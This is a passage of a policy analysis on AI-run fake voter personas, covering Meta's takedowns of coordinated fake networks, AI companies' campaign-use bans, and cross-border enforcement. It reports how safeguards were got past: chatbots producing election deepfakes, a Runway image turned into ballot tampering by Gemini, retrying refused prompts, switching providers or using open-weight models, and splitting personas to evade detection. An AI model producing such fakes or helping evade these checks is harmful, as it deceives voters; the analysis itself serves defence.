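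A legislature could instead require identifiers only for agents run by campaigns, political committees and their paid vendors. This would fit the existing disclosure rules for campaign spending and would not apply to ordinary voters. The rule could fix the weaknesses of Web Bot Auth by requiring operators to sign the text of each message and keep their logs and public keys for five years, the time the FEC has to seek a penalty. A voter who suspected that a "volunteer" was a machine could then find out from the vendor's records. The fake voters would remain outside the system. Failing to register could itself be an offense, which would be easier to prove than intent to deceive, but someone would still have to find the operator.

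Of these options, only requiring a credential for every account would force the operator of a fake network to get one for each persona. It would also burden everyone else the most, including people who can't get a credential or don't trust the issuers. In the United States, a law imposing this requirement would probably face a First Amendment challenge, but a platform could adopt the same rule on its own.

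A platform could also let anyone post but count only verified accounts when it decides what is trending or whose posts to promote. Adler and colleagues suggest boosting or labeling verified accounts. Voters without a credential could still post anonymously, but an operator would have to rent credentials for his fake accounts to be counted. This seems a better compromise than barring unverified users, but it would be premature while so few people have credentials. World ID has only 1.1 million users in North America, so a platform that relied on it today would exclude almost all of its American users from the count.

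## Platform takedowns of coordinated fake accounts

Few social media users have a credential so far, so platforms still deal with most fake voters by finding and removing their accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly reported such removals since 2017. Its rule against coordinated fake accounts resembles a ban on posing as many separate voters, and Meta can enforce it without a court order or proof that software wrote the posts. Meta's takedowns (removals of whole networks of accounts) therefore give some idea of what such a ban could achieve.

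### How a takedown works

In March 2026 Meta described how it had dealt with a network of invented people run from Iran. They included an American political scientist, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist, and they mainly addressed Americans. The case went through six stages:

1. Signal: Meta was already looking for suspicious networks in the region, and its automated systems flagged this one early. Other cases start with a tip. Google analysts supplied one in Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), and OpenAI supplied one in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).
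2. Mapping: Investigators looked for accounts with common infrastructure or behavior. They found a core of "creators" with detailed life stories and a larger ring of "amplifiers" that liked and shared the creators' posts.
3. Decision: Meta concluded that the accounts had broken its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior.
4. Removal: Meta took down 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages.
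5. Report: Meta published its findings. It also posts technical clues for other companies and lets vetted researchers study the public posts of removed networks.
6. Watch for return: The operators soon tried to get back onto Instagram. They no longer bothered with life stories and created simple accounts that did little but comment. Others posed as Americans and stayed almost silent, probably in reserve. Meta removed the new accounts it could link to the network.

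The operation began in 2024 on X, where Meta could not remove anything. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but Meta found that real communities had hardly engaged with them. Follower counts are therefore a poor guide to how many voters a network has reached.

Those who tip off platforms can also have interests of their own. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) recounts that France told Facebook about Russian disinformation in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own fake accounts there. Facebook removed the French network too. In an election, each campaign would have a reason to report its rival's supporters and overlook its own.

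### A rule about conduct

Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, bans using fake accounts, Pages or groups to deceive people about who someone is or where they come from. Meta treats this conduct as coordinated inauthentic behavior if it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are "central to the operation", and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference.

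An earlier version of Meta's rule also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta's staff no longer have to establish this. The current version also drops a ban on deceiving people about how popular something is, although other Meta rules may cover some of that conduct.

The definition does not depend on whether the posts are true. Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters posted it. The campaigns deceive people about who is speaking. Because the rule covers conduct, Meta also does not have to decide which side is right. It has removed one network that Meta (2022) linked to people associated with the US military and another, aimed at Pakistanis,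 that it attributed to the Pakistani military's media wing.

This definition would have covered the 686 fake voters of 2024 if they had been on Facebook. It would not cover the volunteer with one account in her own name or a campaign chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot. It would probably also miss 400 real supporters who lent their accounts to a campaign's agent, since their identities would be genuine. Facebook announced a separate policy in 2021 for real users who coordinate to cause harm. François and douek found that Facebook had used this policy once by that October, against a German protest movement.

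The legal scholar evelyn douek doubts that a conduct rule is neutral. In a Slate essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), she calls the definition of coordination and inauthenticity "far from a value-free judgment call". Most people who post about politics want to be noticed and adjust their posts to the algorithm, so both qualities are matters of degree. This ambiguity is a serious problem in cases like the gun-control app whose users let it tweet for them. It matters less when someone invents hundreds of people, but the company still decides privately which kind of case it is dealing with.

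### The record since 2017

*Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reports that Meta had removed more than 200 networks from 68 countries by the end of 2022. The August 2026 report gives the total only as "hundreds" of networks, which came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the source of 53 networks, Iran of 41 and China of 14. The United States has been the most frequent target.

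Two-thirds of the networks removed up to 2022 wholly or partly targeted people in their own country, although foreign states get most of the attention. In Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, the share was around 90 percent. Many of the Mexican networks had links to marketing or public relations firms, and one of them supported two rivals for the same office.

The domestic share had been rising. ABC7 Chicago's *Online deception campaigns on the rise, new Meta report shows* reports that purely domestic campaigns made up 64 percent of the 52 that Meta removed in 2021, and that domestic campaigns made up 37 percent in 2019. But the August 2026 report gives removal figures for 12 networks, none of which targeted only the operators' own country. The published figures don't show whether domestic operators have become rarer or better hidden, or whether Meta is looking for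 them less or reporting on them less.

The table shows five of the 12 networks. The follower figures add up the audiences of Pages and Instagram accounts, so they count some followers twice.

| Where the operators were | Whom they addressed | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | France, Britain, the United States and five other countries | 1,263 | 280,500 |
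| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 38 | 189,600 |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | 15,200 |
| Russia | Western countries, mainly France | 24 | 400 |

Most of the networks were small. The median across all 12 was about 45 accounts, Pages and groups, with about 19,000 followers. Size and audience were only loosely related. The network run from France and Spain had 38 accounts, Pages and groups but one of the largest followings. It first attracted real people with harmless patriotic advertisements and later put political posts in their feeds.

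Meta doesn't publish the share of networks that return, but at least four of these 12 had links to earlier operations. One of the four was run by a Russian firm behind Doppelganger, an operation that Meta first exposed in 2022 and that was still buying advertisements in 2026. Meta concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Takedowns make violations more expensive because operators lose accounts, but they rarely punish anyone, and prosecution is left to governments.

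Timing determines how much a takedown helps voters. Meta says it removed the Russian network aimed at Hungary before the country's election, but it published the case in August, after the vote. The Iranian accounts posing as Americans became public on August 27, about ten weeks before the midterms (Axios, *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026), so American voters could learn about them before voting.

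### A numerator without a denominator

A count of removed networks doesn't show how many others remained active. The 12 networks Meta removed would be 80 percent of the total if 15 were active, but only 1 percent if 1,200 were. François and douek make this objection to the praise that platforms received after the 2020 election for finding more operations and finding them sooner. The platforms may have improved, but there may also have been more operations to find, or the platforms may have put more cases in the category that gets publicity.

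The number of fake accounts a platform removes can be a misleading guide to how many remain. Meta (2026) reports that Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59 percent. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of fakes among Facebook's daily active users rose from about 4 to about 5 percent. Both figures can rise if people create more fake accounts. Most of these accounts probably have nothing to do with elections, and the figures don't show how many were run by AI agents.

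The count also depends on how platforms classify takedowns. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that attracted Americans with AI-generated images and emotional religious or political posts. Meta treated the case as fraud because the network aimed to steal money through gift cards. Meta also says its threat reports don't cover every action it takes against inauthentic behavior. François and douek found a similar problem at YouTube, which removed videos of fake results on Election Day in 2020 under its spam rules without explanation.

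There are two ways to estimate what the platforms miss. The first compares independent searches. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks in a year, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The platform found 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40 percent, so its 40 networks may be about 40 percent of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The method assumes that the platform and the researchers search independently. If they exchange tips, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate is also too low if some networks are hidden too well for either side to find.

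The other way to estimate how much a platform misses is to plant fake accounts and count how many survive. An audit of ten networks with 20 accounts each would give only about ten independent results if the platform removes whole networks at once. If three of the ten survived, the true rate of missed networks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, so a useful audit would need many more networks.

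The audit would also need permission, because the auditor would otherwise break the rule being tested. The planted accounts would have to avoid deceiving voters, which was the objection to the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. They could avoid this by talking only to one another about a topic like gardening, but then they may be easier to find than a real operation, or platforms may ignore them because they do no harm. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the auditor copy the methods of networks that platforms have already removed.

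### Less frequent reports and less data

Meta's *Threat reporting* lists monthly reports on coordinated networks in 2021. Meta switched to quarterly reports in 2022. After the May 2025 report, the next ones came out in December 2025, March 2026 and August 2026. In 2019, Gleicher promised that Meta would announce takedowns related to a civic event when it made them. If the August 2026 report was the first public account of the network aimed at Hungary, Meta did not keep that promise in this case.

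Other companies never disclosed as much, or have since stopped. By 2021 TikTok had adopted the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in its rules without explaining it. Google published a quarterly bulletin but had never precisely defined what belonged in it. Twitter, now X, offered the most detailed data, a public archive of posts from networks it could attribute to a state. By October 2021 it had not added to the archive for about eight months, although its staff were still removing such networks. Twitter also once told about 1.4 million people that they might have engaged with Russian accounts, but François and douek found that no major platform still routinely sent such notices.

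Outside researchers have lost much of their ability to look for fake accounts independently. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. Meta's archive for vetted researchers is only a partial replacement, because it contains networks that Meta has already found. Researchers can use it to study how those accounts behaved, but not to find networks that Meta missed.

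Researchers still use the older data. In 2026 Di Marco and colleagues used posts from state-backed operations that Twitter had identified to test whether the accounts were well placed to spread a message. They simulated how a post would travel through each retweet network if it started from the removed accounts, and compared this with starting from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the best-connected part of the network. The results varied widely, and several operations did as well as or better than the best-connected accounts. Their separate analysis of Britain's 2019 election found little influence.

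These results suggest that the small audiences of some networks can't be used to judge all of them. But the simulation measures position in a network, not whether anyone changed their mind, and the data predate agents that could write the posts. Without comparable data from 2026, outsiders can't repeat the analysis on current networks.

Publishing everything would have drawbacks too. Some operators want to be caught, and a detailed report can help them look powerful. Before the 2018 midterms, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency published a manifesto telling Americans that it decided who would win. Detailed reports can also teach other operators which mistakes to avoid.

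### Why a platform might hold back

Fake accounts make a platform look busier, which gives it a motive to tolerate them. If Meta's 5 percent estimate is right, removing every fake account from Facebook at once would cut its daily user count by about that much. The money the networks spend on advertising is a much weaker motive. The August report gives advertising totals for only five of the 12 networks, and they add up to about $57,000, which is trivial for Meta.

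Platforms also have a reason to act, because users may leave if fakes crowd out the people they came to talk to. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect companies to limit the problem but not eliminate it. They also expect companies to avoid steps that could alienate powerful politicians and bring partisan attacks. A network that supports an American party has many more defenders in Congress than a Russian network does, and its operators can call the takedown censorship.

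Facebook disclosed several American networks in 2020, including ones linked to the conservative group Turning Point USA and to Roger Stone, an adviser to Donald Trump. François and douek note that neither case appeared in Google's or Twitter's reports, even though both networks had operated on several platforms. Twitter left them out of its archive because no government was involved. The companies that acted against the Turning Point network were criticized for not acting sooner, while Google, which said nothing, avoided that criticism. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can avoid blame by finding fewer networks or disclosing fewer of those it finds.

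A legal duty to report would remove part of that advantage, because every large platform would have to publish the same figures. Schroeder and colleagues propose audited measures of bot traffic and access for independent researchers, and would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account as possibly coordinated. A platform that refused could lose its place in app stores or advertising markets. They also want universities and civil society groups to run a shared observatory that verifies incidents, so that regulators don't depend on what the platforms report.

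Removing a platform from app stores would probably make it respond faster than a fine would, but it would also silence every honest user of that platform. An audit requirement with published methods and a right to appeal seems safer. Choosing what to measure would still be hard, because a company judged by the number of accounts it removes could improve its score by removing real people's accounts. The audit should therefore report both wrongful removals and the fake networks the company missed.

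### When every persona behaves differently

Generative AI is already normal in these operations, and Meta found some in every network described in its August 2026 report. The Israeli network came closest to using AI agents. Its operators, probably working for several paying clients, connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote comments suited to each post. They used a small cluster to target New York's mayoral race. Meta had not yet seen criminals or propagandists use agents on a large scale.

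Meta judges that detection based on behavior still works, because investigators found the removed networks through behavior, technical traces and connections between accounts. But networks that left no such traces would be missing from the report, which weakens this evidence. Meta also describes the defenders' advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite".

Agents weaken the mapping stage first. If an operator's 1,000 personas repeat the same phrases, an investigator who finds one may be able to find 900 more. But if agents give each persona its own habits and vocabulary, she has to rely on shared devices, internet connections or payments. The operator can then divide the personas into 50 groups of 20, each with its own equipment. Each lead lets her remove only 20 personas, so she needs 50 leads to remove them all. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan already used separate operators and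 devices for each of its brands.

The other problem is replacement. If an operator adds personas at a steady rate and the platform removes a fixed share of them every week, the number in use settles at:

Live personas = new personas per week ÷ share removed per week

If an operator creates 100 fake personas a week and the platform removes 10 percent of the operator's personas each week, the total levels off at 1,000. Doubling the removal rate to 20 percent cuts the total to 500, but the operator can restore it by creating 200 a week. This raises the operator's weekly cost from $500 to $1,000 if each persona costs $5, but only from $1 to $2 if each costs one cent, in which case better detection achieves almost nothing.

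However, a replacement is less useful than an old account with followers. A platform could widen that gap by giving new accounts little reach for their first eight weeks. In the example with 10 percent weekly removals, about 430 of the 1,000 live personas would be more than eight weeks old. With 20 percent removals, only about 170 would be, even if the operator created accounts twice as fast to keep 1,000 live. But a real person who joined in October would also have little reach before a November election.

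Operators could respond by preparing accounts early. Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that someone had apparently been storing to sell or use later in scams. Behavioral detectors can't identify unused accounts because there is no activity to analyze. Meta identified the stored accounts partly by their names, which software had assembled into combinations that no Hindi speaker would use. A language model would have chosen better names. A waiting period should therefore count weeks of ordinary activity, not just the age of an account, so that detectors have behavior to observe.

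## AI companies' own bans on campaign use

If a model provider recognizes that a user is creating a fake voter, it can refuse to write the posts or close the account before anything is posted, and it doesn't need a judge's permission. OpenAI already forbids many campaign uses that American law allows. But these rules are terms of service, so a provider can change them whenever it likes, unlike the duties Brazil imposes on AI companies.

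### What OpenAI forbids

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They apply to every user, not only to campaigns. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to:

- write campaign emails, texts, posts, comments or robocalls at scale, or send them automatically
- decide which voter or donor should receive which message
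- run a chatbot or agent that talks with voters, donors, the press or the public
- connect campaign messages to another company's distribution tools
- produce fake endorsements, testimonials or letters from voters

The ban on messages tailored to a person or group holds even if a human reviews each one before it goes out.

Campaigns may still use the models for internal memos, research summaries, budgets, data analysis and cybersecurity. They may also get help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds everyday writing and translation to the permitted uses, and says the company will not run political ads.

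If the volunteer's agent ran on an OpenAI model, its 200 replies would probably break these rules. A campaign chatbot like the one in Wisconsin probably would too, even if it clearly said it was a machine. An American legislature would struggle to defend a ban this broad under the First Amendment, but the amendment does not stop a company from turning away customers. The rules would probably allow simulated polling of the sort Aaru sells, and rightly, because no voter receives a message.

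OpenAI's documents don't quite agree. *Usage policies* (OpenAI, 2026), which contains the formal rules, lists "political campaigning" among the forbidden uses without limiting it to messages at scale. In June, Bernard (2026) pointed out the same mismatch in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. The more detailed restrictions don't specify how many messages count as scaled. A campaign worker who wants one fundraising email will find campaign emails among the prohibited examples and "everyday writing" among the permitted uses.

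### What other providers forbid

Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* also ruled out any use of its tools in political campaigning or lobbying. The company dropped this ban in September 2025. According to its *Usage policy update*, users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company now prohibits uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involve targeting voters.

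Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing its models with 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The legitimate requests, which Claude is supposed to fulfill, include "creating campaign content." A campaign could therefore ask Claude for a batch of posts that OpenAI would forbid, as long as the posts were honest and not aimed at particular voters.

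Bernard found that Google's elections statement cites rules against deception in search, advertising and on YouTube, but does not discuss specific safeguards against making deceptive content with Gemini. Meta's statement does not mention safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot or its Llama models, though Llama's terms of use prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. Perplexity bans the use of its service for political campaigns. As of June, xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy.

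### Are the rules arbitrary?

Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to The Washington Post about where OpenAI draws the line. Under its rules, he said, ChatGPT may help a campaign work out a plan for educating young children, but it may not write the post that advertises the plan on social media. Wilson has a stake in the matter. An earlier interview with him, *The case for more AI in politics*, describes him as the managing partner of an incubator for Republican campaign technology.

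OpenAI first explained its ban before the 2024 elections, when it wrote that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion and would not allow campaign applications until it knew more. It now says that limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

Wilson's example makes some sense on either explanation, since a policy paper persuades few voters until somebody turns it into a message. It is harder to see why a candidate may give a speech that ChatGPT helped write, but her staff may not send a batch of emails it wrote, even after reviewing them. OpenAI could reply that a candidate gives only a few speeches a day, whereas a model can write a different email for every voter. That would justify limiting personalized messages, but it is a weaker reason to ban a single email sent to everyone.

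"More time" also has no end date. Anthropic had the same worry about unknown risks in 2024 but relaxed its rule in 2025.

### How the rules held

In January 2024, OpenAI took its first action against an election chatbot when it cut off access for Delphi, a startup. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, which imitated Representative Dean Phillips, for a super PAC that supported his run for president. The super PAC would try again with an open-source alternative, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The bot was public and the press had covered it, so OpenAI hardly needed to investigate.

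Less visible uses got through. The Mozilla Foundation tested the same policy with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and generated personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

The Washington Post looked for violations in campaign finance filings in 2026. Its analysis, which Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes at length, found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Around 30 political action committees and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700.

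A campaign may use a subscription for memos and budgets, so paying for one does not by itself violate OpenAI's rules. But two of the candidates wrote in their filings that they had used it for advertising, and OpenAI could have read the same filings the reporters did. Consultants told the Post that such disclosures understate how much campaigns use AI to write to voters, and Wilson explained that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Other consultants expected campaigns to pass more of this work to super PACs as the election approached, as they already do with negative ads.

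In late July and early August, Post reporters also asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the prompt about a month later, it refused. ChatGPT also wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the identical prompt within a day.

Inconsistent refusals do little to stop a persistent user. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 80 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of getting at least one answer is 67 percent after five attempts and 89 percent after ten, and an agent can make ten attempts in a few minutes. However, the provider has records of the failed attempts, so an account that keeps rewording a request until it succeeds is easier to pick out than one that asks once.

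Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the rule itself. OpenAI forbids messages at scale, but a single request rarely shows how many people will receive the message. The same fundraising email could go to a few of a candidate's relatives or to 50,000 strangers. Judging each prompt separately therefore involves guesswork, so the company would need to look at all of an account's activity over days or weeks.

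### The safeguard tests before the midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran the most detailed tests of 2026. They covered false claims and fake images, not agents, but an agent that spreads fakes needs a model that will make them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that all six chatbots in the first part of the study consistently declined to endorse false election claims in text. In the tests of images, audio and video, however, every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

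The Atlantic described what appear to be the same tests in October. An extract in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) calls the results "ominous" and adds two examples: a man holding a foreign passport while trying to vote, and deepfake videos of government officials.

In the first round, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it as fictional, and refused to remove the watermark. A faster version of ChatGPT removed it on request. This failure matters for any ban that providers enforce, because OpenAI had a safeguard but had not applied it to all of its models.

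The other failure involved two companies' tools. The researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it produced the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did. Gemini had received only the picture and the editing instruction, not the original request to Runway.

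By October OpenAI had fixed the problem in ChatGPT, which now responded to such prompts with cartoons, and the slower version refused to make the memo. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one of six companies. When the researchers asked Grok about its limits, it replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities".

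OpenAI's progress suggests that a provider can close gaps within months if it wants to. It would lose little money, since even its largest political customer in the Post's analysis spent less than $10,000. The political risk may be greater. Axios reported that Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones, so strict enforcement would fall mostly on Republicans. Bernard notes that AI companies are already defending themselves against accusations from the right that their models are biased.

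### What a provider can see

When someone writes campaign posts with a chatbot, the provider has the prompts, the answers, any uploaded files and the user's account history, plus payment details if the user subscribes. If the model works through a linked tool, such as an email account, the provider may also be able to see what it sends and to whom. This is better evidence than a social platform has. For example, the provider can recognize a request for 500 voters with different names and hometowns, all supporting the same candidate, without a statistical detector.

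Once she copies the text out of the chat window, the provider can't see whether she uses the 500 voters for accounts on X, characters in a novel or a training exercise for a campaign's staff.

The provider may not know who the client is either, because when a vendor builds a texting agent on the provider's model, the provider's customer is the vendor. The prompts will probably name the candidate the agent has to promote, but they need not identify who is paying. In the Dean.Bot case, OpenAI could punish only Delphi, and the super PAC that had wanted the bot was free to look for another supplier.

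Investigators can fill some of these gaps by searching the open web as well as their own records. OpenAI's inquiry into the Russian accounts it banned in August 2026 started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a wider operation around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied and misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI's report describes the operators' AI activity separately from what they did without AI.

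A platform can see which accounts publish an operation's posts, when and to whom. If the platform and the AI company share information, as OpenAI and Meta did in 2026, they can match instructions to accounts. But this reduces users' privacy. People use chatbots to test political arguments they would not make in public, and OpenAI encourages them to. A search for fake voters would have to cover those conversations, and sharing the results would spread them further.

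### Covert operations that providers banned

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the abuse it finds. In June 2026 it accused a Chinese technology company of using ChatGPT to manipulate Americans' opinions on two issues, according to Viviani's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026). Naming a company is a better result than most takedowns of fake accounts achieve.

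In October OpenAI banned two more groups, one Russian and one Iranian, that had hidden behind what it called false fronts (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran*). Ahmed reports that the Iranian group invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. About a dozen outlets worldwide published its articles, some of which touched on US politics (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The Russian group aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire employees who did not know whom they were working for.

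Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts whose users wrote and distributed material for Russian state media. The users had amplified invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections. The announcement came about a year after the vote, too late for Moldovan voters to take it into account.

All of these operators were foreign. OpenAI's rules also apply to an American consultant who runs fake voters, but he is harder to recognize because he writes in his own language about his own elections, doesn't need to disguise his country, and looks more like a legitimate customer. Bernard found that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentioned no operations that used Google's own AI products. Operators may have avoided Gemini, or Google may not have detected or reported their use of it.

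The operators' penalty was losing their accounts. A provider can't fine anyone, and the US government has become less able to take over a case. Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech.

### Switching providers and using resellers

A campaign that OpenAI turns away can switch to a competitor without much difficulty, and may not break any rule by doing so. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Gemini, Axios reported. A texting vendor could test its agent on several models and keep whichever one followed the campaign's instructions.

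In June 2026, callers to the campaign line of Vincent Orange, a candidate for mayor of Washington, D.C., heard his voice answer their questions with the help of AI, according to The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI*. OpenAI's rules would prohibit this use of its models, but another provider might allow it.

Resellers give customers direct access to many companies' models through one account. The AI company then sees requests from the reseller, which may be the only party that knows who sent them. The version of OpenAI's policies that took effect on November 20, 2026, 17 days after the midterms, requires such services to get OpenAI's review and approval in advance. The rule exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features, which seem to include campaign texting products.

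OpenAI once checked applications much more closely. The changelog of its policies shows that developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company switched to monitoring for violations. In 2021 it clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets. With registration, OpenAI would have known about a product like Dean.Bot before its launch. But reviewing every application delays many harmless ones, and a dishonest developer could describe a network of fake voters as a customer service tool.

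### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, and no company receives their prompts or can switch the model off. Llama's terms of use still ban disinformation when a user runs the model at home, but Meta has no way to see what that user writes with it.

Operators have known for years that they can switch models. The people behind the 686 fake voters of 2024 moved from an OpenAI model to Dolphin partway through their campaign, and Dean Phillips's supporters reportedly had a similar idea. A strict provider may therefore lose track of the users it most wants to watch. If it monitored a fake network for a week before closing the accounts, it could learn more and warn the platforms, but the network would keep posting during that week.

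Even so, Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, when they could have downloaded a capable model for free. Convenience and quality apparently outweighed the risk of a ban. But providers can report only on the operators who stayed with them, so this evidence leaves out any who switched to downloaded models.

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a provider's ban can at least delay access to new abilities. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much that delay might matter. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company checked for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were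 the only models tested that completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

The models refused less reliably when a simulated user led them through an operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 90 percent of the time. Both were tested without the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to models in public use.

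If open-weight models trailed by six months, an operator could have downloaded one with the April models' abilities by October, just before the midterms, and trained away its refusals. If they trailed by a year, the operator would have to wait until April 2027. Provider bans are therefore most useful against tasks that only the newest models can do, such as running a long campaign with little supervision. They are much less useful against short replies to strangers' posts, which Dolphin was already writing in 2024.

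## Operators and services in other countries

A government can do more than close a foreign operator's accounts, though most of its powers are weaker abroad. The table lists what it can do when an operator, server or model is in another country. Two of the examples concern Doppelganger, the Russian operation that researchers exposed in September 2022.

| Tool | What the state needs | How long it took |
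|---|---|---|
| Request for legal help | A treaty and a willing foreign government | About 10 months on average for requests to the United States, by a 2013 estimate |
| Indictment | Named suspects, and probable cause that they committed a crime | 15 months after the 2016 election for the Internet Research Agency |
| Sanctions | A legal basis and a decision by the executive, without a trial | 10 months after Doppelganger's exposure in the EU, 18 in the United States |
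| Domain seizure | A court warrant, and a domain company within reach | Almost two years after Doppelganger's exposure |
| Blocking order | Local internet providers that have to obey | About a day for X in Brazil |
| Annulled vote | A court with the power to void an election | 12 days after the first round in Romania |

### Asking another country for records

An investigator who traces a fake voter's account to a VPN company abroad can't order that company to hand over its records. Her government has to request them under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The other government checks the request and has a local court or prosecutor order the company to produce the records, which are then sent back through the two governments. Many countries help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, and posting as a voter who doesn't exist often isn't a crime there.

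If investigators had to trace an operator through a VPN company, then a server host, then a payment firm, each in a different country, three successive requests of ten months each would take two and a half years. The companies might have deleted their logs by then. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a full request, but Russia and China have not joined it.

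Who runs a server matters more than where it is. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American warrant covers data that an American company stores abroad, so investigators don't need a treaty to get the data X or OpenAI holds on a Russian customer. The EU's e-evidence regulation, with a starting date of August 18, 2026, goes further. It lets a prosecutor in one member state order a company that serves customers in the EU to produce data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. These orders are available only in criminal cases, so an election authority that enforced a ban through administrative fines couldn't use them.

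### The Internet Research Agency

On February 16, 2018, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies over the 2016 election. One of the companies was the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg troll farm whose staff had posed as Americans online. The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the work of the FEC, the Justice Department and the State Department, so prosecutors didn't have to argue that each post was illegal.

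The prosecutors had good evidence, partly because the agency employed so many people. Two of the defendants had traveled around the United States to gather information. Another had written to a relative that the FBI had discovered the work and that she was busy covering her tracks. An operation run by AI agents would leave less evidence of this kind. But Schroeder and colleagues expect people to keep supplying strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms for now, so prosecutors would still have somebody to name.

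The case went wrong when Concord Management and Consulting, a company accused of funding the agency, hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty. Concord had no presence in the United States and, as a company, could not be arrested, so it risked little by appearing in court. Appearing gave its lawyers the right to see evidence. In January 2019 prosecutors told the court that someone had put altered versions of case material online to discredit the investigation.

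The Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord and its sister company, Concord Catering, on March 16, 2020, weeks before the trial. It argued that Concord was using the case to learn how the United States detects interference, without any real risk of punishment. A decision about classified material had also weakened the evidence prosecutors could present. The charges against the agency and the 13 Russians stayed in place, but none of them has stood trial.

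Authorities could reach the agency's American supplier much more easily than the agency itself. Richard Pinedo, a Californian who sold bank account numbers online, had unknowingly supplied some to the Russians. He pleaded guilty to identity fraud and was sentenced to six months in prison and six months of home confinement.

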